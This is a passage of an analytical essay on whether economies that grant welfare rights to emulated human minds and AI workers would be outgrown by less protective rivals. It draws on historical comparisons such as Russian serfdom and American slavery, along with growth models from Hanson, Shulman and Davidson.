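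How much a right to continue would slow growth also depends on what the right includes. Shulman and Bostrom note that a firm could immediately replace a deleted mind with a copy of the newest edition, and expect economic pressure to make such replacement very frequent. If older copies had a right to their jobs or to full-speed hardware, that would delay each improvement. If they had only a right to exist, the firm could retire them, run them at a slower speed, and give their hardware to their successors.

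Retiring a worker costs very little if its career was long. At a thousandth of normal speed, a retired copy in the example needs hardware worth 6 and costs 2 a year to run. But an employer who used three fresh copies a day on each machine would create 1,095 retirees per machine each year. Their hardware would cost 6,570 a year, more than half the surplus, and running costs would rise by 2,190 every year. The firm could not keep growing unless it employed each copy for longer.

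The firm could keep its eight-hour workers by retiring them to a ten-thousandth of normal speed, and its growth rate would then be about 1.87. Each retiree would experience less than an hour a year. Storing them without running them would take even less computing power. Bostrom and Shulman similarly suggest keeping the saved states of early AI systems and compensating the systems later. In 2012, Shulman had already considered postponing welfare. Whether storage respects a right to continue probably depends on how likely anyone is to restart the stored copy.

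### Consent and inspection

An employer could avoid almost all of this cost if its workers agreed to be deleted. Shulman cites a 2009 survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted, or leaned towards, the view that a person survives when a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought she dies. Some emulations might regard deletion as losing a few hours of memory. Hanson adds that they could agree to the terms before they were copied. A law that only stopped employers from deleting unwilling copies would then have little effect on growth, apart from the cost of keeping those who changed their minds.

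Requiring consent to copying slows growth only slightly for a similar reason, since copies of one willing lawyer can fill a whole profession. The economy loses output if the best lawyer refuses and the next best is less able. If that reduced earnings by 5 per cent, growth in the example would drop from 2 to 1.88.

But a rule that slows growth this little may protect very few copies. Bostrom and Shulman warn that one unusually compliant person could make enough copies of herself to form an enormous exploited underclass whose members had all consented. An employer might also train or alter a mind until it agreed. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that consent is not a reliable safeguard, even for AIs as capable as a human adult. A government that took this seriously would set minimum conditions that workers couldn't waive, and would have to accept the higher costs of pay and rest.

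Enforcing welfare protection would also require finding out what happens inside privately owned computers. Hanson told io9 that the further a minimum wage rose above the market wage, the more eagerly people would evade it with hidden copies of themselves, and that enforcement might have to be draconian. In the example, an employer would save 4,000 a year on every hidden copy. If inspectors found one in ten of these copies each year, the fine would have to exceed 40,000 per copy to make cheating unprofitable, and with fewer inspectors it would have to be higher.

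Human inspectors would be too slow to watch workers who think a thousand times faster. Shulman suggests that a state could staff its police with copies of one trusted emulation, perhaps as many as one for every other resident, and restart them often from the same saved state so that their loyalties didn't drift. One inspector per worker would lower growth in the example to 0.83, while one per hundred would hardly affect it. Bostrom and Shulman add that an inspector could have full access to a computer, report any crimes and then discard its memories to protect private information. A protective economy would presumably have to ask its inspectors to consent to this, because it resembles deleting workers at the end of a shift.

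Nobody knows how many inspectors it would take to enforce the protections, especially if employers used cryptography to hide their copies. Weak enforcement would leave the hidden copies unprotected, but it would slow the protective economy's growth only slightly, because hidden copies produce goods and pay for more copies just as legal ones do.

### Workers who want little

Giving emulations comfort would slow growth much less than giving them free time. Hanson says in the io9 interview that luxurious virtual surroundings would cost little compared with running the brain, and that emulations need never feel hunger or disease. If comfort added 5 per cent to running costs in the example, growth would drop from 2 to 1.98.

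Employers could also choose to copy people who like to work. Someone who would work on her days off anyway loses nothing under a contract without them, and a protective economy that respected her wishes would lose no output. In his Econlib review, the economist Bryan Caplan objects that such selection would go much further than Hanson allows. Since employers could copy anyone, he asks why they wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life.

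In a follow-up post, Caplan (2016) argues that most emulations would effectively be slaves. He expects them to get little sympathy from people and little protection from the law. He also thinks employers' only selfish reason not to enslave workers is usually that they don't know how much each worker can do. Copying would remove that reason, because an employer could give a few dozen copies life-or-death incentives, measure what they achieved, and punish every later copy that fell short. Caplan adds that kindness would cost more and more as the economy expanded. That is true of the fixed payment of 4,000, which takes up more of the surplus as wages fall, but need not be true of cheap comforts.

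Hanson answers in *The Future of Slavery*, on Overcoming Bias, that close control suits simple work such as rowing a galley, while complex jobs require motivation, judgement and attention. He adds that employers who wanted part of a worker's income could lend to her instead of owning her. He also finds little sign that employers value docility. Psychologists associate it with neuroticism, and neurotic people tend to be less productive. He based this on a quick survey of research on slavery, and Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, considers parts of that survey wrong.

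Peter McCluskey, a reader of Caplan's post, doubted that owners would know their workers so well. If a human checked on them once a day, three or four years would pass for the workers between checks. Owners could employ fast emulations as overseers, but McCluskey expects them to sympathize with their staff as much as human managers do.

If Caplan is right about selection, protection could barely slow growth, because the workers would rarely use their rights. It would slow growth more if the protective economy required rest and a private life for workers whom employers had selected for not wanting them, or if it barred firms from selecting this way, so that they had to employ people who wanted time off.

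### Could rights raise output?

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that some protections would make an economy grow faster. In Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, they consider AI workers with human-level abilities and some goals of their own, and propose that the law let these workers own property, make contracts and sue anyone who harms them. They support this with evidence from serfdom and other unfree labour, and with four economic mechanisms.

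Workers have a reason to work harder if they keep some of what they produce, and to innovate if they own their inventions. Free workers can also follow higher wages to the jobs where they are most valuable, whereas an owner might forbid a brilliant researcher to join a competitor. Workers who can hold property and sign contracts can pay damages and keep binding promises, so strangers can safely do business with them. Salib and Goldstein think surveillance and punishment would be poor substitutes for these rights, partly because no overseer knows where each worker would be most useful.

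They accept that the AIs would consume part of the output. Even if the AIs took half of it, humans would be better off once faster growth had made the economy more than twice as large as one without rights. A protective economy that competes with other jurisdictions faces a harder test, because it must make up for the extra consumption at once or fall behind. In the example, a copy that receives 4,000 a year for its own use must earn 18,000 instead of 14,000 to keep growth at 2, so it must produce 29 per cent more. If it received 400, it would have to produce about 3 per cent more.

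Emulations certainly have goals of their own, so the argument about effort applies to them at least as well as to AI. But competition pushes their wages towards subsistence, so even a free worker has little to keep. An employer could also detect slacking more easily by comparing each copy with thousands of others in the same situation.

The larger difficulty is that Salib and Goldstein defend property, contract and protection from harm, not a minimum wage, days off or a right to continued existence. A lax economy could adopt much of what they defend and still let landlords delete any emulation that couldn't pay for its hardware. It might then gain the extra effort and innovation without the cost of welfare. Salib and Goldstein do give a reason to doubt that a lax economy would adopt these protections: unfree labour can be very profitable for owners while making everyone else poorer, and the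 owners can use their wealth to defend it politically. A protective economy could therefore grow faster than one where slaveholders wrote the laws, but probably not faster than one that gave emulations only economic freedom. Their companion article, *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), is about the danger of conflict between humans and AI rather than prosperity.

### Could AI do the work instead?

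If AI without morally relevant experience could do the same jobs at the same cost, a protective economy could give most of its work to AI and treat its emulations well. If emulations held one job in ten, spending 4,000 on each would cost an average of 400 per worker, and growth in the example would be 1.93, with a doubling time of 4.3 months. If AI were cheaper than emulations, even a lax economy would have little reason to copy people, so its freedom to do so would hardly affect growth.

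Hanson rules this out in his scenario by assuming that AI is very hard to build. He told io9 that experienced AI researchers typically said their fields had come 5 to 10 per cent of the way to human ability in the previous twenty years, with no sign of acceleration. At that rate, the rest would take two to four centuries. In his 1994 essay, he accepted that the upload era would end once human-level AI was available at a competitive cost.

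That estimate looks much too slow in 2026. AI systems now write software, draft documents and carry out some research tasks, the kind of desk work Hanson expected most emulations to do. People still supervise much of it, and robots have made less progress with physical work, so AI can't yet replace human labour in general. But AI has many years to improve before anyone can emulate a human brain, and by then there may be only a few jobs in which a human mind is worth the extra computing.

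Another way to avoid slowing growth would be to remove conscious experience from emulations. One reader of Caplan's review suggested keeping the intellect and cutting out self-awareness. Hanson replied that nobody knows of a separate part of the brain that produces self-awareness and could be removed without damaging the rest. Caplan doubts that emulations would be conscious at all. If he is right, protecting them would slow growth without benefiting anyone.

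Similar doubts apply to AI. Sunstein (2026) argues in *Does AI Have Rights?* that an AI has moral rights if and only if it can experience emotions such as sadness, joy or distress. Bostrom and Shulman think it isn't obvious whether present or near-term systems are conscious to some degree, and they believe systems built very differently from brains could be conscious. A cautious protective economy might therefore give its AI workers rest, pay and continued existence too. It would then bear much the same costs as it does for emulations, and a lax economy would bear none of them.

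## Have economies that treated workers worse outgrown others?

Nobody can yet compare two emulation economies, but economists have compared some economies where rulers or landowners treated workers badly with neighbouring ones that treated them better. The prehistoric spread of farming favours the argument most, because farmers replaced foragers across most of the world even though the first farmers were probably less healthy.

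### Farmers and foragers

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi uses the rise of farming as his main example of competition producing a result that hardly anyone would have chosen. Farming yields more food per acre than hunting and gathering, so farming societies could support more people. As they grew, they fought foragers for land and tended to win because they outnumbered them. Over thousands of years, the foragers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. They couldn't have collectively chosen a different outcome, because nobody in the Stone Age could coordinate people across continents.

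Skeletons of early farmers show more tooth decay than those of foragers, and more signs of infection and poor nutrition. Discover's *Grain, disease, and innovation* describes a review of this research. A 1984 volume had found that health declined in 19 of 21 societies that took up farming, and most later studies also found that people became shorter. Discover's writer thinks the review's abstract makes the evidence sound more clear-cut than it is.

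One explanation for why populations grew while health got worse is that a body has only so much energy to divide between growing, fighting disease and having children, and farming shifted the balance towards children. No written accounts explain why people gave up foraging. In the Hear This Idea interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi accepts that the example may be wrong and that farming may have been the better life.

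Farming populations outgrew foraging ones because of a tiny difference in growth rates. At Hanson's doubling time of 900 years, farming populations would have grown 32-fold in 4,500 years, while foragers hardly grew at all. In the invented example above, where welfare spending creates a growth gap of 0.67 a year, the lax economy would gain a 32-fold lead in about five years.

Foragers are a poor match for a protective economy, though, because a protective economy has emulations and copies them. Foragers had no crops, so they are more like the places in Hanson's argument that keep emulations out. Farmers also didn't win by treating anyone badly, since much of their ill health came from their diet and from living close together.

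A closer match would be two farming societies with the same crops, one of which had fewer children so that people could live better. North-western Europe did something like this. *European Marriage Patterns in Perspective* (Hajnal, 1965) showed that women there typically married in their mid-twenties and many never married, while women further east married younger and almost all married. Faster-growing neighbours did not overrun the region, and part of it later industrialised first. One region proves little, but population size clearly didn't decide every contest between farming societies.

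### Freeing the serfs

Studies of coerced labour come closer to testing whether worse treatment speeds growth, because coerced workers often grew the same crops as free workers nearby. Russian landlords could sell their serfs, stop them from leaving and raise their dues at will, until the government freed them in 1861. In *Economic Effects of the Abolition of Serfdom*, Markevich and Zhuravskaya (2018) compared provinces where serfs made up different shares of the rural population, from almost none in one province to 83 per cent in another. If serfdom had held back output, then after 1861 output should have risen further above its earlier trend in provinces with more serfs.

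Provinces that relied mostly on serfs had lagged behind before 1861, but they improved more afterwards and partly caught up. These provinces might have differed in other ways, so Markevich and Zhuravskaya also used only the differences in serfdom that went back to Catherine the Great's seizure of church estates a century earlier, and they still found a gain.

*This land is my land* (2018), a summary from the American Economic Association, reports that the abolition of serfdom raised Russia's GDP by 17.7 per cent in the second half of the nineteenth century. Output rose by 16 per cent in agriculture and 37 per cent in industry. People born into former serf families after emancipation grew 0.78 centimetres taller than they would have under serfdom. Three-quarters of emancipation's effect came within ten years, which suggests that people worked differently as soon as they were free.

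The likely reason is what economists call the ratchet effect. A serf who produced more one year could expect his landlord to demand more the next, so it was safer to hold back. Emancipation fixed the dues, so former serfs could keep whatever they produced beyond them. In an earlier draft, *The Economic Effects of the Abolition of Serfdom* (2017), Markevich and Zhuravskaya found that emancipation raised farm productivity only in provinces where landlords had been unable to commit to stable dues. They also estimated that Russia would have been about 50 per cent richer by 1913 if it had freed the serfs in 1820, though the estimate depends on several strong assumptions.

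If freedom raised workers' productivity by the same 17.7 per cent in the example above, the protective economy's growth would rise from 1.33 to about 1.75 a year, compared with 2 in the lax economy. The gain per freed worker in Russia was probably larger, since fewer than half of rural people were serfs. With a gain of 40 per cent, the protective economy would grow at about 2.27 a year and overtake the lax one.

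That assumes the lax economy treats emulations as serfs. But emancipation did not include paid rest or a guaranteed income, and neither do the rights that Salib and Goldstein defend, so a lax economy could offer emulations the same terms.

Another part of the Russian reform looked more like welfare, and it slowed growth. The government transferred land to peasant communes, most of which periodically redistributed it among households for fairness. This gave peasants less reason to improve land they might lose, a problem that didn't arise in communes that let families keep their plots. AEA reports that the land reform cancelled almost half of emancipation's effect on productivity, mainly because of the communes that redistributed land.

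Military competition helped create serfdom in Russia and later helped end it. The economists Matranga and Natkhov found that serfdom was especially common along a line of forts against nomadic raiders, where the state paid cavalrymen by giving them estates and peasants to work the land. Serfdom lasted in its harshest form for 212 years, until the government abolished it after Russia lost the Crimean War. So a state may keep coerced labour to pay for its army, even if that slows economic growth.

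### Peru's mining draft

From 1573 to 1812, the Spanish government forced more than 200 communities in Peru and Bolivia to send a seventh of their adult men to silver and mercury mines. *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (Dell, 2010) compares districts just inside the boundary of this draft, the mita, with districts just outside it. It uses a stretch of the boundary where altitude and ethnic make-up were similar on both sides, and where tax records from just before the draft showed no difference.

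In modern surveys, households inside the boundary consume about 25 per cent less than those outside it, and stunted growth among children is about six percentage points more common inside. The districts inside had less schooling historically, and they still have worse road connections and more subsistence farmers.

Outside the boundary, however, large landowners ran estates with workers attached to them, so Dell compares two systems that both restricted workers. The Spanish government had kept such estates out of the draft area so that they wouldn't compete with the mines for labour. Dell suggests that established landowners had secure property and enough political influence to get roads built. Peasants inside the boundary lost much of their land after the draft ended. Her results are strong evidence that the draft did lasting damage, but they don't show that free labour would have produced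 faster growth. A lax emulation economy with secure property might have more in common with the landowners' districts than with those under the draft.

### Slavery in the Americas

In *Slavery, Inequality, and Economic Development in the Americas*, Nunn (2007) compared slavery in 1750 with income per person in 2000 across 29 economies. The relationship alone was weak enough to be due to chance. After he accounted for which European power had colonised each place and its population density in 1750, the places with more slavery were much poorer.

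Enslaved people made up 90 per cent of Jamaica's population in 1750. Nunn's estimate implies that if the share had been 46 per cent, as in the Bahamas, Jamaica's income per person in 2000 would have been $11,580 instead of $3,640. Much of this difference depends on including the United States and Canada, which had relatively little slavery and are now rich. Without them, his estimate is about half as large, and Jamaica's implied income is roughly $6,800. Nunn considers the evidence suggestive, not conclusive, because poor growing conditions or other early differences might have caused both slavery and later poverty.

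He found the same pattern among 12 former British colonies in the Caribbean, which had more in common with one another. Slavery outside plantations appeared to do at least as much harm as plantation slavery. This counts against the theory that slavery held back growth mainly by creating a small class of rich planters.

All these incomes date from long after slavery ended. Sokoloff and Engerman (2000) point out that the parts of the Americas that drew most migrants before 1800 fell behind the United States and Canada only later. Haiti, whose economy relied mostly on slave labour, was the most prosperous colony in the Americas in the eighteenth century. If the damage takes generations to appear, a lax emulation economy that doubles every year or two could overtake its rivals before then. But the damage would appear much sooner if it comes through the workers' own choices, as it did under serfdom.

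### The dispute over the US South

Fogel and Engerman (1974) calculated in *Time on the Cross* that southern slave farms produced 35 per cent more than northern family farms from the same land, labour and capital. They attributed the difference to large farms, close management and intense work. If they were right, coercion could greatly raise output in simple work that an overseer could easily watch.

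Wright (1978) replied in *The Political Economy of the Cotton South* that the figures came from a year with an exceptional cotton crop and strong demand. He argued that the slave farms looked efficient largely because they grew more cotton. Olmstead and Rhode (2008) found that the amount of cotton each enslaved worker picked in a day rose about fourfold between 1801 and 1862. As Markevich and Zhuravskaya note, Olmstead and Rhode attribute the South's high productivity to better varieties of cotton rather than to how owners organised labour.

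There is less doubt that output per person fell sharply after emancipation. The war had done great damage, but freed people also worked less. In *One Kind of Freedom*, Ransom and Sutch (1977) estimated that hours worked per head in the freed population fell by 28 to 37 per cent. Part of the fall came from women and children leaving the fields. The shorter hours counted as lost output, although the rest made freed people better off. Cutting hours by a third in the emulation example would lower growth from 2 to 1.22 a year, unless the rested workers did more in each hour.

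Slave farms may have been efficient, but the slave states did not outgrow the free ones. The 1790 census counted about two million people each in the northern and southern states. By 1860, the free states and territories had about 19 million people and the slave states had 12 million. Most immigrants went north, where they could find farms and wages without competing with slave labour. As with farmers and foragers, the side with more people won the eventual war, but this time that side treated its workers better.

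### What copying would change

A lax emulation economy wouldn't need to attract immigrants, because it could make its own workers. Slaveholders could not do this quickly. The enslaved population of the United States grew from about 1.2 million in 1810 to 4 million in 1860, doubling in almost 30 years. A planter who wanted more workers sooner had to buy them from another planter, which raised the price of slaves without adding any workers to the economy, whereas an employer who spent the same money on a copy would add a worker.

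Wright later argued that southern slaveholders had little reason to build towns and roads, because most of their wealth was in enslaved people, whom they could move to better land. Owners of emulations might also move their workers easily, but they would have to invest in hardware and power stations, which stay where they are. The South's fairly slow development is therefore weak evidence that a lax emulation economy would stagnate.

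Coercion also discouraged workers from learning, since a landlord could take whatever a new skill earned. An emulation would arrive already trained, but her employer would still need her to be willing to learn new things and suggest improvements. The ratchet effect could also return. If employers test a few copies to set targets for the rest, as Caplan expects, a tested copy who cares about the later ones has a reason to hide how fast she can work. Serfs held back for a similar reason, but no one has studied whether people would do this for copies of themselves.

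### Modern labour standards

Competition could also weaken protection even if no country is conquered or outgrown. Firms might move to countries with looser rules, and governments might loosen their own rules to keep them. Economists call this a race to the bottom, and have looked for it in where firms invest and how governments change their laws.

Weak labour standards don't seem to do much to attract foreign investors. *Core Labour Standards and Foreign Direct Investment* (Kucera, 2002) compared countries by their rules on unions, child labour, forced labour and the treatment of women. It found no solid evidence that foreign investors preferred countries where workers had fewer rights, and where it found a clear relationship, stronger rights went with more investment. Companies also care about market size, workers' skills and political stability, and countries with better standards often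 offer more of these, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the standards themselves.

Governments may loosen their rules anyway. In *A Race to the Bottom in Labor Standards?*, Davies and Vadlamannati (2013) studied 135 countries from 1985 to 2002 and found that a country's labor standards tended to fall when other countries' standards did. The link was stronger for enforcement than for written law, and strongest among countries whose standards were already weak. If both studies are right, governments give up protections and get little investment in return. So Bostrom's worry that states would repeal protections before any rival reached them is realistic, even if the rival's advantage turns out to be small.

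Trade can also raise labour standards. Greenhill, Mosley and Prakash (2009), in *Trade-Based Diffusion of Labor Rights*, followed 90 developing countries and found that those exporting to countries with strong labour laws tended to adopt stronger laws themselves. The link was weaker for employers' practices than for the laws. A large economy that protects emulated minds might similarly refuse to buy from firms that delete their workers, but it would have to find out how work was done inside foreign computers.

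Emulations would make it much easier for employers to leave a country. A clothing company that moves abroad has to find a building and train new staff, but a firm of emulations could send its whole trained workforce abroad as files, if the new country had spare hardware.

Assadi thinks the weak competitive pressure of recent centuries may be temporary. Countries now keep many rules that he considers costly, such as tighter restrictions on nuclear power than on more dangerous fossil fuels. He argues that they can keep these rules because income is far above subsistence and because technology changes too fast for competition to eliminate practices that suit one period badly. With unlimited copying, wages could return to subsistence within years, while technology might keep changing for much longer.

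## How long could a head start hold off a faster-growing rival?

Hanson expects a few places to leave emulations unrestricted. These could be small countries, which would start far behind even if they grew faster. Australia, for example, produces about 1.5 per cent of world output. If it alone left emulations unrestricted, the protective economies together would start out about 66 times as large.

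How long a head start lasted would depend on the difference in growth rates, and on whether growth is steady or speeds up as an economy gets larger.

### Steady growth

Write R for the head start, the ratio by which the protective economy is larger when the lax one begins to grow fast. If the lax economy grows at a steady rate g₁ and the protective one at a lower rate g₂, then after t years the protective economy is R·e^(−(g₁ − g₂)t) times as large as its rival. The two are equal when

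t = ln R / (g₁ − g₂)

so the catch-up time is the natural logarithm of the head start divided by the growth gap. In the invented example above, where spending 4,000 a year on each copy's welfare cut growth from 2 to 1.33, a tenfold head start lasts about 3.5 years and a hundredfold one about 6.9. The table adds three smaller gaps from the same example.

| Welfare rule | Growth gap a year | Twofold head start | Tenfold | Hundredfold |
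|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 a year per copy, while wages are high | 0.67 | 1 year | 3.5 years | 6.9 years |
| 4,000 a year per copy, once wages have fallen | 0.27 | 2.6 years | 8.5 years | 17 years |
| Consent procedure costing 300 per new copy | 0.10 | 6.9 years | 23 years | 46 years |
| 400 a year per copy, once wages have fallen | 0.04 | 17 years | 58 years | 115 years |

Halving the gap in growth rates doubles the time the rival needs to catch up. Doubling the head start adds much less, because catch-up time is proportional to the logarithm of the head start. A protective economy ten times as large as its rival would have to be a hundred times as large to gain as much time as it would from halving the gap. A government that wanted to delay its rival would therefore do better to reduce how much its welfare rules slow growth than to look for more allies.

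At the largest gap in the table, Australia would overtake the rest of the world in 6.3 years. At a gap of 0.27, which fits better with how fast factories and power stations could multiply, it would take between 15 and 16 years. After another 15 to 16 years, Australia would be 66 times as large as everyone else combined. So if growth is steady, a head start only delays when the faster economy overtakes, unless both reach a limit on growth first.

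A protective economy could also get a head start by copying emulations first. If two economies are the same size and the protective one starts T years early, it will be e^(g₂T) times as large as the lax one when the lax one starts. The lax economy then needs T·g₂/(g₁ − g₂) years to catch up. With growth rates of 1.33 for the protective economy and 2 for the lax one, each year of starting early keeps the protective economy ahead for about two years after the lax one starts. With the slower rates behind the 0.27 gap, each year of starting early keeps it ahead for only about ten months.

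### Growth that speeds up

The result can be quite different if larger economies grow faster. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce almost all the world's output without attacking anyone. He calls the essay speculative, and it concerns AI that can do all human work, not emulations. But copying emulations would create the same feedback loop between output and the number of workers. Davidson thinks this loop, together with those already in the economy, would make growth superexponential, meaning the growth rate itself would keep rising.

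He illustrates this with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is an economy's output at the start and k measures how strongly its size speeds up its growth. Output rises by kY² a year, so the growth rate is kY, and an economy that doubles in size also doubles its growth rate. After 1/(kY₀) years the formula gives infinite output, so it can only describe the period before some limit slows growth down.

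Suppose a lax economy has an output of 1 and initially grows at 10 per cent a year. A protective economy is three times as large, but its welfare rules make k, the growth rate per unit of output, 30 per cent lower. Its growth rate is therefore 3 × 0.7 = 2.1 times as high, or 21 per cent, and the gap between the two rates keeps widening.

| Years | Lax output | Protective output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
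| 0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 5.2 | 4 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 19 | 11 |
| 4.5 | 1.8 | 55 | 30 |

When growth accelerates, a head start can decide the outcome permanently. To pull away like this, the protective economy must start out larger than its rival by a factor greater than the rival's k divided by its own. If its k is 30 per cent lower, it must start more than 1.43 times as large. If it started only 1.2 times as large, the lax economy would overtake it after about five and a half years and then leave it behind. If a rule cut k as severely as an eight-hour day cut growth in the earlier example, from 2 to 0.44, the protective economy would have to start at least four and a half times as large.

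Davidson explains this by measuring the lead in years. If one country is 50 per cent larger than another and both grow at 3 per cent a year, the smaller one is about 14 years behind. It stays 14 years behind if both follow the same accelerating path. But once output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, which makes the leader 128 times as large.

Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect even AI that can do all human work to speed up growth much. Among those who do expect much faster growth, Hanson (2008), in *Emulations Go Foom*, thinks an emulation economy would settle into a new steady rate, as economies did after the arrival of farming and industry, because people would make the easy discoveries first and later ones would be harder. He adds that within a few years the economy might speed up again or reach its ultimate limits. This disagreement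 makes it hard to claim both that growth will be very fast and that lax economies are certain to win. If growth is steady, as Hanson assumes, even a tiny lax state eventually overtakes the world, but on Davidson's assumption it never catches a large protective economy unless the welfare rules there are extremely costly.

### Trading blocs

Countries trade, so the economy whose size matters may be a whole trading bloc. Davidson points out that the United States, with about a quarter of world output, couldn't outgrow the rest of the world on its own, because the other countries could trade with one another and grow faster. To outgrow the rest, a country or bloc needs more than half of world output. By his figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together have just over half.

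If protection lowers k, a protective bloc needs more than half of world output. It would need about 59 per cent if k were 30 per cent lower, and about 82 per cent if a rule lowered k as much as the eight-hour day. The countries on Davidson's list would fall short in both cases. They would need to persuade China or India to adopt similar rules, or find ways to protect emulations that lower k less.

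No country or bloc makes everything it needs. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a country without access to them would have to rediscover decades of engineering. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. But a country with more than half of world output would keep that share, and if its economy was doubling every year, it would soon recover. It might also end trade gradually, or threaten to stop trading to get a deal that preserved its lead.

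Davidson then considers whether a bloc that outgrew the rest would set a dangerous precedent. If 51 people out of 100 equally rich ones form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the other 25. The 51 might foresee this and prefer not to start. Davidson doubts that this would stop them, mainly because a shared ideology could hold a bloc together and a national government could stop parts of its country from breaking away. Concern for emulations might be such an ideology, but a member that quietly dropped its welfare rules would grow faster while still benefiting from the bloc's trade.

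### Britain's rise

Davidson thinks one country might come to produce more than half of world output without allies. He notes that Britain's share rose eightfold, from 1 per cent in 1500 to 8 per cent in 1900. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would produce about 72 per cent of world output, and a similar rise would take China to two-thirds. Assadi describes a larger change, from about 1 per cent to about 15 per cent, and suggests that a similar acceleration might take some country from 15 per cent of world output to 95 per cent.

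Davidson's figures are close to those in *The World Economy* (2001) by the economic historian Angus Maddison, who put Britain's share of world output at 1.1 per cent in 1500, 2.9 per cent in 1700, 5.2 per cent in 1820 and about 9 per cent at its peak in 1870. Assadi cites no data for his 15 per cent, which is well above that peak. His own figures also would not take a country to 95 per cent. An economy that goes from 1 to 15 per cent grows about 17-fold relative to the rest of the world. The same relative growth would take a country from 15 per cent to about 75 per cent.

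But more than half of Davidson's eightfold rise came before 1820, when factories were still a small part of the British economy. From 1700 to 1870, Britain's output grew only a little over threefold relative to the rest of the world's. The same relative growth would raise the United States to just over half of world output, and a country with 15 per cent to about 37 per cent. Britain's growth gap over those years was about 0.007 a year, roughly a hundredth of the largest gap in the table above. An emulation economy might achieve in two years the relative growth that took Britain 170 years, but only if its rivals did not speed up too. Assadi accepts that many countries might accelerate at nearly the same time, leaving the balance between them unchanged.

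Britain's share fell after 1870 as other countries industrialised. Parliament had tried to slow their progress by banning skilled craftsmen from emigrating until 1824 and restricting machinery exports until 1843. Samuel Slater, who had learned to run water-powered spinning machines as an apprentice in Derbyshire, left for America anyway in 1789 and rebuilt the machines from memory.

### The spread of techniques

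In the Forethought essay, Davidson treats technological diffusion, the spread of techniques from the economy that developed them to others, as the most serious objection to his argument. Countries behind the leader can copy techniques that the leader had to discover, which helped Japan and then China grow much faster than the United States for decades. More recently, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model partly by copying American training methods. Davidson thinks that spies and hackers would be hard to stop and that a rival could take apart any chip or robot it managed to buy.

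A government that wanted to outgrow the world would also have to stop its own firms from selling abroad. Such sales make both buyer and seller richer, but people in the buyer's country learn how to make the product. Davidson gives the example of American AI showing German workers how to build better robots in German factories. Those robots would then build more robots in Germany. AI companies would earn a great deal from such deals because most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States.

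He concludes that a leading country or bloc could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large, coordinated effort to keep its techniques from spreading. He is unsure whether anyone would make that effort. He thinks the most likely case is that the United States and its allies extend their existing export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

Some readers of the essay thought Davidson overestimated diffusion. One argued that if the leader's economy progressed at a hundred times the normal speed, foreign engineers would still need months to take a product apart and work out how to make it, and by then it would be obsolete. Davidson replied that AI would speed up copying as much as inventing. But the reader had assumed that only the leader had superhuman AI, while Davidson had assumed that other countries had it too, perhaps a few months later.

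Davidson's assumption suits emulations better. Lax and protective economies both have them, so whichever falls behind could set thousands of fast emulated engineers to work on the other's products. Theft might also become far more valuable. Slater could take only what he remembered, and then had to build the machines himself. A thief who copied an emulated engineer's file would have everything she knew, and could run as many copies of her as his hardware allowed. A protective economy would also have reason to guard such files for the engineer's sake, since a stolen copy of her would wake up in a place that gave her no rights.

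If a protective economy has better techniques than its rival, their diffusion shortens its head start. Suppose it is ten times as large as the rival, and superior techniques account for a factor of three. If the lax economy copies them all, the head start falls to a factor of about 3.3, and at a growth gap of 0.67 the catch-up time drops from 3.5 years to 1.8. If the protective economy has the worse techniques, it gains from diffusion, but it can't adopt those its laws forbid, such as deleting an emulated surgeon after every shift. So even complete diffusion would leave the part of the growth gap that comes from the welfare rules.

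Diffusion has a larger effect if growth speeds up with size. The protective economy in the second table extends its lead because its growth depends on its own output. If techniques spread freely, growth in each economy might depend on their combined output instead. With a k 30 per cent lower, the protective economy would then grow 30 per cent more slowly than the lax one, whatever its size. It would grow only 13-fold while the lax economy grew 39-fold, which would erase a threefold head start. With complete diffusion, a head start again only delays the rival, so a large protective bloc would have good reason to keep its techniques to itself.

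### The first emulation project

Hanson and Shulman argued in 2008 about how long the first group to build a working emulation could stay ahead. Hanson expected dozens of groups to try once a 1 per cent chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. He couldn't imagine many different ways to emulate a brain, so he thought competitors could quickly copy whichever one worked and the leader would be at most about a year ahead.

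The leader would then have to make its emulation cheaper. Hanson thought a few important insights would help, but that most of the savings would come from thousands of small improvements, and that a single group was unlikely to find them all first. Different groups might be the first to emulate a brain, to sell emulations and to make them very cheap. He thought a leading nation might become as dominant as Britain once was, but wouldn't take over the world. He noted that humans gained a vast lead over other animals because other animals couldn't copy human innovations, whereas farmers and industrialists had much smaller leads because their neighbours could copy them.

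Shulman replied in comments and in his own post, *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*. He thought the lead would grow as soon as running an emulated engineer cost less than hiring a human one. Until then, the project would have depended on a few thousand people. After that, it could run millions of copies of its best engineers, limited only by hardware, which a government could supply by giving the project the country's data centres.

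In his simple model, the project's knowledge of emulation design, s, grows at the rate h·e, where h is the amount of hardware and e is the number of emulated researchers each unit of hardware can run. Better designs are more efficient, so e rises with s. If e rises in proportion to s, knowledge grows at a steady exponential rate, and ten times as much hardware makes that rate ten times as high. If e rises faster than s, growth accelerates. If it rises more slowly, progress slows as improvements become harder to find. Shulman thought that a sudden increase in hardware would set off an explosive improvement, but how long it would last depends on how e changes with s, which nobody knows.

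Hanson called this "a basic economic confusion". He argued that a group that is good at making emulations can earn a lot of money but isn't necessarily better at finding ways to make them cheaper. Every emulation it uses for research is one it can't rent out, and anyone else with money can invest in research too. James Miller added that a rival with good prospects could borrow whatever it needed. Shulman answered that until somebody offered cheap emulated researchers for sale, rivals couldn't hire them, and the leader would get vastly more research per dollar.

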